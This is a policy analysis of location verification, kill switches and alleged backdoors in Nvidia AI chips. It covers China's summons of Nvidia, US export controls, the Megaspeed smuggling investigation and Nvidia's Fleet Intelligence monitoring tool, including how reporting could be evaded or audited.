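On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. It told the company to explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold in China and to submit supporting material, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The US government had allowed sales of the chip to resume only about two weeks earlier.

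The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) also quotes it as saying that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The regulator mentioned "serious security issues" but did not describe any. Its public case therefore rested on what some American politicians wanted and what some experts believed possible, neither of which shows that an H20 contained such a function. The claim about maturity was reasonable for location, since Nvidia's data-centre chips could already sign a reply, but much weaker for shutdown, because Petrie's licensing scheme was still only a paper.

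Three Chinese laws gave the regulator its authority: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If officials find a significant risk, each law lets them summon the company and require it to fix the problem. Geopolitechs explains that a summons is not normally a penalty and puts the largest likely fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

The more serious threat was a formal cybersecurity review. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure in China had to remove its products. Suspicion of foreign hardware also extended well beyond Nvidia. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices through hidden functions, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic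 chips.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). In August it published a longer statement, aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," the company wrote. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

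Nvidia's denial fits what outsiders have learned about its chips. Revoking a certificate sends nothing to the GPU, and someone with access to the server has to install new firmware. But Nvidia encrypts some of that firmware and publishes only part of the design, so a Chinese laboratory would struggle to confirm the denial. Nvidia was asking the regulator to trust it, though the regulator had published no technical evidence for doubting the denial.

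### Chinese purchases and later statements

In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources. The guidance was strongest for work related to government or national security. Such guidance would be expected if officials took the backdoor risk seriously, but it would also suit a policy of promoting Chinese chips.

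The Chinese authorities were still willing to allow some Nvidia imports. The US approved export licences for the more powerful H200 in December 2025, and by March 2026 China had begun to approve imports and Nvidia had reported the first orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. If the authorities were sincerely concerned about American control, they were apparently not concerned enough to keep out a chip that Chinese companies badly wanted.

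Those sales didn't last. In August 2026, Nvidia said its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In November, the company said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. The backdoor allegation may have contributed, but American licensing policy also changed repeatedly over the same period, and American officials had annoyed Chinese buyers by publicly dismissing the H20 as outdated. No available figures show how much each factor mattered.

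Chinese officials' statements from November 2026 concern a different grievance. On 12 November, asked about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought H200s, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to the US "overstretching" national security (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). The same day, Beijing dismissed American spying claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade" (The New Indian Express, *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'*, 2026). On 17 November, Mao's colleague Guo Jiakun called US export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*).

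In these statements Beijing complains that America withholds its chips, whereas in 2025 it complained that the chips might be dangerous. It may still believe they are, since reporters were asking about other things. If Nvidia required a tracking agent abroad, Beijing would have an obvious reason to raise the concern again.

### The security objection

A function that reports on a chip or disables it needs code with special access, and usually keys that authorise its use. That code can have flaws, and companies sometimes lose control of their keys, as Nvidia did with two signing certificates in 2022. Because makers sell the same chips everywhere, a weakness in a function aimed at smugglers would also affect lawful users.

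The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group that opposes the Chip Security Act, warns that attackers who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where the chips in government, military and infrastructure systems are. They might also use the mechanism to break in and disrupt or disable the chips. Older chips could keep the flaw for as long as they were in use, even if lawmakers later changed the requirements.

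Nvidia makes a similar case against kill switches. It notes that its GPUs are used in MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems, and argues that systems should have several layers of security so that no single weakness can bring them down. If every chip had an off-switch, an attacker who gained control of the mechanism could disable a huge number of systems.

The risk is real, but Nvidia already accepts a version of it. Someone who stole its firmware signing key could sign an update that disabled GPUs, though they would still have to get it installed. Nvidia presumably keeps the update system because it considers the ability to fix flaws worth the risk. The existence of a privileged function therefore isn't enough to settle the argument, which depends on how much the function adds to the existing risk and whether its benefit justifies the addition.

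The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks add little risk. GPUs can already prove their identity through attestation, which cloud companies use. A software update could add ping-based checks over the same authenticated channels without touching the customer's computations. Erich Grunewald made the same point to Transformer about existing attestation, and Transformer reported a successful demonstration on H100s. Independent experts told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

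Nvidia has since supplied the best evidence for this reply by building Fleet Intelligence. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, also says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the bill's requirements. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

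The Action Fund overstates its case. It quotes Nvidia as conceding that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional". That word is the point in dispute, since the bill would make verification compulsory.

It also claims that timing can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). At the speed of light in fibre, the whole round trip, including the time the chip takes to sign, would have to finish within 0.8 milliseconds. Some data centres near a landmark server might meet that limit, but many would not.

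Reusing attestation still leaves some new risk, because somebody has to collect the results. Over time the collector would build a map of much of the world's AI hardware, which spies and thieves would want. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 export-controlled Nvidia chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava found the chips through Nvidia monitoring software that data centres install for their own use but sometimes leave visible from outside.

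Lava could not tell where the chips were, but it learned something their owner surely wanted to keep secret. The case supports both the worry that reporting tools leak information and the Action Fund's observation that operators already run such tools for commercial reasons.

The Action Fund adds that under the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify the government only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits official surveillance but does not prevent theft of the data from the companies. The bill would also accept on-site audits, which are probably the better option for the most sensitive sites because a military data centre would not have to send its location anywhere.

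### Why disabling is riskier than reporting

The consequences of a failure depend on what the function can do.

| Failure | Location report | Expiring licence | Disable command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the authorising key | False reports about a chip's location | Licences for smuggled chips | Lawful chips stop |
| The server's data leaks | Locations become known | Licence holders become known | Potential targets become known |
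| The server goes offline | No new reports; chips keep running | Chips stop as their licences expire | Chips keep running; nobody can disable them |
| The code has a flaw | Possible access to the host computer | Lawful chips stop, or unlicensed ones run | An outsider may be able to stop chips |

A well-isolated location agent mostly fails by giving out wrong information or revealing too much. That can do serious harm if the information concerns a military site, but the GPUs keep working. A disabling function can interrupt whatever the chips were doing, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that this could endanger lives in a hospital without a backup system.

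The argument for reusing attestation therefore doesn't apply to disabling chips, because it relies on location software being able to read data without affecting performance, while a licence check must be able to stop the chip to be useful. The Action Fund doesn't extend the argument to disabling. It says it opposes kill switches too, and cites the bill's clause on them. It disagrees with Nvidia only about whether a report that the owner can't freely refuse belongs in the same category as a kill switch.

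### Whether reporting leads to disabling

Some opponents of location reporting worry mainly about the controls that would follow it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points to a section of the Senate bill that would have officials study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The Action Fund says the bill requires no kill switch. Both can be true, because a law can require only reporting now while commissioning research into stronger controls.

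Foster's plans are the most direct evidence. In May 2025 he told Reuters he planned to introduce a bill covering both tracking and a way to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced later that month, would require only location checks. Infobae reported that in November 2026, while the Senate was considering whether to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, he announced a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence.

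At least one sponsor, Foster, wants to go further, but he wanted licensing before Nvidia had released any location tool, so the tool did not give him the idea. The tool could give other lawmakers less reason to disable chips if reporting deters smugglers, but demand for an off-switch will grow if it shows thousands of GPUs in Shenzhen that officials can do nothing about.

Fleet Intelligence went from an optional product to a requirement for some customers within about a year, which shows how quickly voluntary reporting can become compulsory. The agent still can't stop a chip, so the change isn't evidence of a move towards disabling chips.

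A location system would supply some of what a licensing scheme needs, including an authenticated way to identify each chip and a record of who has it. Petrie's design would still need firmware that checks licences, protection against reusing them, and a signing key with somebody to hold it.

Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's server and only reads data, so Nvidia could not turn it into an off-switch by changing a setting. An off-switch would need new firmware, which would take about as much work whether or not Fleet Intelligence existed. The ownership records would help more, because they would make disabling chips easier to administer, though also easier to confine to a smuggler's chips.

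The legal steps are less predictable. Congress could pass something like Foster's 2027 proposal. The Commerce Department might also try to make licensing firmware a condition of export, since US law already gives it broad authority to block or allow sales of advanced chips without Congress. Either route would work best for new sales, because the US would still need a way to make owners of chips already abroad install the update.

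Leaving out the location report would give limited protection to an owner who fears a later off-switch, because Nvidia can sign new firmware either way. A firm right to decline an update and keep using the chip would protect the owner better.

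## Who inspects the chips and who inspects the mechanism

An official may want to know whether the GPUs that a Malaysian company bought are still in its server room and under its control. The company may want to know whether those GPUs contain a function that Nvidia hasn't disclosed. These questions require separate audits, and a GPU could pass either one and fail the other. For example, a GPU in its declared rack could have a hidden disable command in its firmware, while one that had been moved to Shenzhen could be running firmware that anyone can read.

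### End-use checks

BIS audits foreign buyers through end-use checks. Its officials visit a company before an export to see whether it is a plausible customer, or after delivery to see whether it still has the goods and uses them as promised. The Export Control Reform Act authorises both kinds of visit, but it gives BIS no right to enter buildings abroad, so the agency needs the host country's consent. If a buyer refuses a visit, BIS can only respond from outside the country, for example by denying the buyer future exports.

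BIS also has some leverage over host governments. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter export rules. A government that kept refusing end-use checks would presumably risk both. The rule also makes exporters and data centres investigate their own customers, which shifts some of the work from BIS to companies.

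Checking every chip by hand would take a long time. If a team could read the serial numbers of 1,000 GPUs a day, it would need 136 working days to see the 136,000 that Megaspeed reportedly imported. Sampling is much faster. Suppose a share f of the GPUs is missing, and the inspector picks n of them at random from the sales records and asks to see each one. The chance that she picks at least one missing GPU is

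1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

| Share of GPUs missing | Random picks needed for a 95% chance of choosing a missing one |
|---|---|
| 37% | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first row roughly matches the share of Megaspeed's imports that Nvidia's count left out (50,000 of 136,000). Checking seven GPUs picked at random would probably have revealed the gap, although a GPU that isn't on its shelf may be in another warehouse or out for repair.

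The calculation works only if the inspector has a complete list of sales and chooses which GPUs to check. If the owner chooses, the inspector could check thousands of GPUs and learn nothing about the missing ones.

### Notice, and who does the inspecting

Owners who expect a visit can prepare for it, as smugglers have reportedly done by copying serial numbers onto other servers. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*, a Greek summary of reporting by The Information, reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into smuggling, and that Nvidia then asked the server makers Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Five unnamed smugglers said that Supermicro's recent checks had not caught them. Anonymous smugglers' claims about their own success are unreliable, but prosecutors later charged several Supermicro employees over diverted servers, so Supermicro was a questionable choice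 of inspector.

An owner given a week's notice of an inspection can relabel servers or bring some in from another site, while an hour's notice leaves little time for either. But BIS can't always keep a visit secret when local officials have to arrange it. An inspector can partly compensate by having each chosen GPU sign a random number on the spot, since copying a GPU's sticker doesn't copy its device key. Visiting all of an owner's sites on the same day would also prevent the owner from showing the same servers twice.

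| Inspector | How it gets in | Why its findings may be unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Host country's consent | It relies on companies for sales records |
| Nvidia | The customer's wish to keep buying | It loses revenue if it finds a problem |
| Server maker | The customer's wish to keep buying | It made the sale, and knows only its own sales |
| Law firm hired by the owner | The owner's invitation | The owner pays for the work and may control what becomes public |

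An inspector that the exporting government paid and that neither Nvidia nor the customer chose would have fewer conflicts of interest, but someone would still have to grant it access.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. BIS, Nvidia and the Singapore police have all examined it, but the public still can't tell whether its chips stayed where they should.

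The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department gave the official timeline in a joint statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an in-person end-use check. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement doesn't give the result of the check or announce any charges.

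Nvidia made its own visits to 12 facilities owned by eight companies in three countries, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Nvidia sent its inventory checks to BIS and told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. Trade records showed that its figures left out 50,000 chips sold through hardware partners. When Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia said in December that it had checked additional warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it declined to give a number.

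This explanation may be true, in which case nothing was missing and Nvidia's earlier count was incomplete. Without the number, outsiders can't compare Nvidia's findings with the trade records. Bloomberg also reported that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having any Megaspeed hardware. A subtenant or confusion between affiliates might explain this, but Nvidia declined to comment.

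Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up. He said Nvidia eventually got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

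tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, Huang riferisce lo stop a Megaspeed* describes this as a refusal of access, which is stronger than Huang's own words. His account is also second-hand. He testified that he had learned the circumstances of Teter's decision only that week, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Megaspeed maintains that it cooperated with US inspections, as CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company might open its doors to BIS agents and still keep some boxes from a supplier.

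The boxes also show a limit of location verification. A GPU that isn't plugged in can't answer a ping, so a server in Malaysia would have received no reply from either a boxed GPU or a smuggled one. A regulator could set a deadline for each chip's first reply and send an inspector to look for those that miss it.

Megaspeed still received chips after it was put on the no-sell list. Malaysian trade records for November 2025, five months after the listing, show that the company took in about $787 million worth of Nvidia GB300 processors, at least 17,544 in total. The processors may have come through hardware partners or from earlier orders. That same month, Nvidia said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and was told it did not. This is hard to reconcile with a decision in June to stop selling, unless the decision covered only some sales.

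On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. American exporters now need a licence to supply them, and applications face a presumption of denial. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule cites a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but does not find that any diversion took place.

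Sources disagree about how much the listing blocks. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that it lacks a designation covering chips made abroad, and most of Nvidia's are made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced AI processors wherever they are made, so the gap would affect only less powerful products.

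At the hearing, Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, which he had denied in 2025. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). But he also testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating the company and its affiliates.

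Senator Elizabeth Warren went further, accusing Huang of lying about having counted every Megaspeed chip and saying that those chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She based this allegation on press reports and offered no new evidence for it in her opening statement.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It told Bloomberg that Singapore's investigation had ended earlier in 2026 with no action against it, although The Straits Times described the inquiry as ongoing after the blacklisting. The company has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs. A full count that listed each chip's identity and location, and let an outsider choose some to inspect, would be better evidence than anything either side has published. A total without those details, from a firm that Megaspeed pays, would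 be much weaker evidence.

Diversion therefore remains unproven after at least two years of investigation. The evidence does establish that Nvidia gave BIS an incomplete count and, despite having every technical advantage, had trouble determining where one customer's chips were.

### Where a hidden function could be

Inspecting the mechanism is harder than inspecting the chips in one respect, because an owner checking for a backdoor has to establish that something doesn't exist, while an inspector checking for a GPU knows what to look for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

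If someone at Nvidia, or a government pressing Nvidia, wanted to add a secret disable command, the easiest place to put it would be the firmware's source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. Publishing the code would let outsiders look for the command, but they might miss it, because firmware can be very long and a skilled programmer can disguise a harmful function as an ordinary mistake. Publication also wouldn't show that a GPU is running the published code.

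A careful saboteur would therefore leave the public source clean and add the command to the machine code that Nvidia ships. In 2024 an engineer discovered a similarly hidden backdoor in xz, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. Part of the code that activated the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public repository.

Reproducible builds address this problem. Compiling, the step that turns source code into machine code, often gives slightly different results each time, because the software records the date or the name of a folder. A reproducible build removes these differences. Anyone who starts with the same source and tools then gets exactly the same file and can check Nvidia's release in four steps:

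1. Compile the published source.
2. Compute the result's cryptographic fingerprint.
3. Compare it with the fingerprint of Nvidia's release, leaving out the signature, which only Nvidia can make.
4. Compare it with the measurement in the GPU's attestation.

If all of these match, the release came from the published source and the GPU reports having loaded it. For current GPUs, Nvidia would first have to publish the firmware's source and an unencrypted copy of each release. The last step also relies on the chip's root of trust to measure the firmware correctly, which compiling the source can't verify.

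Nvidia could still sign a special version for one customer. Everyone else would compile the ordinary release, find that it matched, and have no reason to suspect anything. A public log of signed firmware would make this much harder. Nvidia would have to publish the fingerprint of every release in the log, and customers would refuse to trust a GPU whose firmware wasn't listed. The special version would either fail the check or appear in public, where people could ask what it was for. Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from iPhones. A phone sends its data only to servers that can prove they run software listed in the log.

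The log needs protection against undetected editing. Its operator combines the fingerprints of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing any old entry changes that final fingerprint. Proving that a release is in a log of a million entries takes only 20 intermediate fingerprints, because each round of pairing halves the number of items and 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. A dishonest operator could still show one log to a targeted customer and another to everyone else, so outside witnesses would need to sign the final fingerprint and compare what they signed.

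A log would also help if thieves stole Nvidia's firmware key. They could sign a false release, but customers who required a log entry would reject it unless the thieves logged it. If they did, Nvidia would see a release it hadn't made. The log lets everyone see that a release exists, but it can't show whether the release is safe.

### Looking inside the silicon

None of these checks would find a command built into the chip's circuits. To find it, a laboratory has to open the package, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. This destroys the chip, so a laboratory can inspect only a sample of chips this way.

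The formula for missing GPUs also applies to altered chips. If a factory had altered a tenth of its chips, a random sample of 50 would include at least one altered chip 99.5% of the time. If it had altered only 100 chips out of a million, all for one customer, the chance would be 0.5%. A worried customer would do better to sacrifice chips from its own delivery for testing. At $30,000 each, 50 chips would cost $1.5 million before laboratory fees, which is affordable for a government but not for a small cloud company.

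Even if the sample includes an altered chip, the laboratory must recognise the alteration among some 80 billion transistors, and a small change may barely affect the visible layout. If the hidden function was part of Nvidia's original design, the chip will match that design. Someone would then have to review the design itself, which Nvidia keeps as a trade secret.

States have a similar problem when they inspect each other. Harack and colleagues observe that the openness that would show a state is keeping an agreement may also make that state less secure. They think rules on data centre computing are largely unverifiable today but could become verifiable after a few years of serious work. One scheme they describe would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and send sensitive calculations to a separate data centre that all sides had inspected.

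This approach is more promising than auditing every part of a GPU because a small device with one job has far fewer places to hide a function, and rivals could examine it together before anyone installed it. FlexHEG's open design relies on the same advantage. Inspecting either one would not reveal what else is inside the GPU, so an owner who fears a disable command in the main chip would still have to trust Nvidia or pay for the laboratory inspection.

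### Who checks the verifier

Whoever receives reports of chips' identity and location can tell how many GPUs a company has, where they are and when a new site starts up. Adding power readings might show when a large training run began. A government could use this information to plan sanctions or espionage. Nvidia has commercial uses for it, since the company decides which customers get scarce chips and, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) mentions, provides extensive financing to other technology companies.

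How long the verifier keeps the data matters as much as what it collects. The verifier needs little more than the date and place of the last valid reply to spot a chip that has stopped replying, but investigators will want a longer history. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. If Nvidia had been collecting location reports and deleting them after 90 days, it would have had none from 2024 to hand over. US export rules have long required exporters to keep transaction records for five years, and officials may well want the same for location data.

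A compromise would be to delete detailed readings after a few months, keep one confirmed location per chip per quarter, and preserve all data on a chip once it comes under investigation. Neoclouds that have to give Nvidia this data through Fleet Intelligence should ask it to state in writing how long it keeps the data, who can see it, and for what purpose.

The verifier may also fail to act on what it knows. Bloomberg reported that in late summer 2025 Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS, about the Megaspeed investigation. Unnamed sources said that in the following weeks BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, and could not mention Megaspeed in outside communications. The sources did not know whether Teter had asked for anything specific. BIS replied that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book", and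 Nvidia said it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the case, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

If those reports are accurate, better location data would not have helped much, because the obstacle was inside the agency. A tamper-evident record of each alert and the official response would at least let Congress or an inspector general find out later what happened. BIS could also test Nvidia by placing a few of its own GPUs with cooperative operators, moving some of them without warning, and checking whether Nvidia reported the change.

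An owner who loses access to chips has few ways to object. A supplier can put a company on its no-sell list without public notice (The Legal 500, *The Megaspeed Investigation*, 2026), so the company may learn of the decision only when its orders stop. The Entity List is public, but the committee of government departments that manages it adds a company by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote (Federal Register, 2024), so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want to remove it.

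One of the companies listed with Megaspeed, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had lent money to a Megaspeed affiliate. Apex is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which calls the listing "erroneous", says Apex never diverted restricted chips, and has promised to pursue "all legal avenues". Its legal options are limited because of the statute's exemption from ordinary judicial review.

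A mistaken location alert should be easier to correct than a blacklisting, because the owner can prove where the chip is. The owner would need a right to see the timing data behind the alert and to demand a prompt visit from an inspector who works for neither Nvidia nor the owner. If the inspector finds the chip in its rack and watches it sign a fresh number, the verifier should have to withdraw the alert and notify everyone who received it.

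## What counts as deployed, and how many chips are covered

A location alert can only concern a chip that has reported at least once, and most chips never have. When Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the US, it said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Coverage also doesn't necessarily mean that anybody has verified a GPU's location.

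### From design to enforcement

A mechanism goes through several stages before it has any effect on smugglers:

1. Designed: somebody has described it in enough detail to build.
2. Demonstrated: it has worked on real hardware.
3. Shipped: chips in data centres contain the parts it needs.
4. Switched on: owners are running it.
5. Required: an owner loses something by not running it.
6. Checked: somebody outside the company looks at the results.
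7. Acted on: a bad result leads to a visit, a fine or a refused sale.

Nvidia could fairly call a mechanism deployed once its chips contain it, while an export official might call it deployed only once its results lead to inspections. For location verification, these two stages are years apart. H100s have contained a device key that can sign a reply since Nvidia began selling them in 2022, but Nvidia didn't release Fleet Intelligence for general use until May 2026.

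The stages don't always come in this order. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Fleet Intelligence was still six months from general release, so the requirement came before the tool. A company can also meet a reporting requirement with a spreadsheet, without collecting any data from the chips themselves.

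| Mechanism | Furthest stage by December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of identity and firmware | Switched on for some GPUs | Cloud companies use it; Fleet Intelligence runs it daily on enrolled Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs |
| Location verification | Switched on for some GPUs; requirement announced | Nvidia's statement of 30 November, which gives no start date |
| Workload reporting | Parts shipped | GPUs report power and utilisation, but attestation covers the firmware, not these readings |
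| Limits on connection | Parts shipped | Blackwell can encrypt links between GPUs, but a cap would need its own rules and keys |
| Operating licences in firmware | Designed | Petrie's 2024 paper |
| Off-switches in silicon | Designed | Ansari found no working prototypes in April 2026 |
| FlexHEG | Early prototype | A proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts |

A mechanism's feasibility is a poor guide to how soon it will reach the next stage. Ansari rated licensing on current GPUs "near-term", and in 2024 Petrie thought a proof of concept would take about three months. Two years later, Nvidia has announced no firmware for it. Location verification moved much faster once Nvidia decided to build a product.

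### Fleet Intelligence, December 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature that would arrive first on Blackwell chips, and that the company was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia then announced the product as an opt-in service for monitoring GPUs, promoting it mainly as a way to save power, avoid overheating and find failing parts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the software might do little against smugglers because installing it was optional.

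Nvidia made the service generally available on 11 May 2026, after testing it with early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. It offered the service free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants.

Nvidia first made enrolment mandatory in early November, for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment stayed voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia hadn't said whether existing partners would have to join. Less than four weeks later, it extended the requirement to non-US neoclouds in general.

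The wording is "will require", so as of early December 2026 the requirement has only been announced. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't given a start date or explained how it will verify location during audits. The announcement also doesn't define "neocloud", which matters because smugglers can also buy chips outside neoclouds. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by C4ADS, a nonprofit, that found restricted processors reaching China through research initiatives and shell companies. A research institute with 500 GPUs and no rental business would presumably fall outside the rule.

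### What the agent reports, and to whom

Someone with administrator access to a server installs the agent, creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website and runs a command that links the server to the service. The server appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* page. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors.

Fleet Intelligence also checks the integrity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs daily through attestation, with Nvidia's own service as the verifier. It doesn't run this check on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, although their hardware has device keys and can sign attestations for confidential computing.

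The customer sees the results on its dashboard. Nvidia hosts the service, according to its *Troubleshooting* guide, so the data goes to a server Nvidia runs. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Both can be true if some customers don't supply a location, or if their agreements restrict what Nvidia may look at. Nvidia should say which explanation applies to neoclouds that must enroll.

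Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify their chips for BIS audits, so BIS apparently relies on what customers show it. An older manual, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, describes an inventory report that customers can download as a CSV file. Anyone can edit a CSV file, so an auditor would do better to get the records directly from Nvidia. That version kept data for 365 days by default, but customers could change the period, so an auditor would also want to stop a company under suspicion from shortening it.

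### Three kinds of location evidence

The manuals give the most detail about a location label called a compute zone. The older guide suggests using zones to group machines in the same data centre, state or country. The customer supplies the label when enrolling a server and can later overwrite or clear it, according to Nvidia's *Usage* page. If the customer leaves it out, the dashboard shows "Unassigned". This is a sensible way to organise an inventory, but the label doesn't prove where a server is, because a technician in Shenzhen could enrol one under "Johor".

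Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* also has a location field for each machine, according to its release notes. The service could fill that field from the label, from the server's internet address or by timing replies.

In December 2025, an Nvidia official described estimating a chip's location from timing. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the estimate could identify the country where a chip was operating. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that it is about as accurate as locating a device by its internet address, which would often be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

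However, methods with similar accuracy may differ in how well they resist cheating. Suppose a smuggler moves an enrolled Blackwell GPU to Shenzhen and sends its traffic through a rented server in Singapore. The label still reads "Singapore", and the internet address is also in Singapore because it belongs to the rented server. The daily integrity check passes too, because the GPU is genuine and can sign its measurements from anywhere with a connection. Only the timing reveals the move, because each reply has to travel from Shenzhen.

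With an H100, the smuggler may be able to fake the reports without keeping the GPU. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify it, so an owner could alter its copy to report GPUs that had left the building. Fleet Intelligence has no signed measurements from Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, to check those reports against. Nvidia's figure of 100,000 covered GPUs probably includes Hopper GPUs, and if so, the only evidence for some of them comes from the owner's software.

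An owner can also stop the reports. A single command removes the server's credentials, and the agent then sends Nvidia nothing until someone enrols it again. Nvidia recommends that command for retiring a machine, switching to another service or fixing a login problem. Uninstalling the agent or blocking its connection at the firewall also stops the reports, and the GPU keeps computing in every case. How well the requirement works therefore depends on what Nvidia does to a company that stops reporting, which Nvidia hasn't disclosed.

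### How many GPUs there are

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a number that a single fleet can match or exceed. Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000. Nvidia says it developed the tool using its experience running "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" in its own cloud service, so its own fleet was larger than the total the tool covers.

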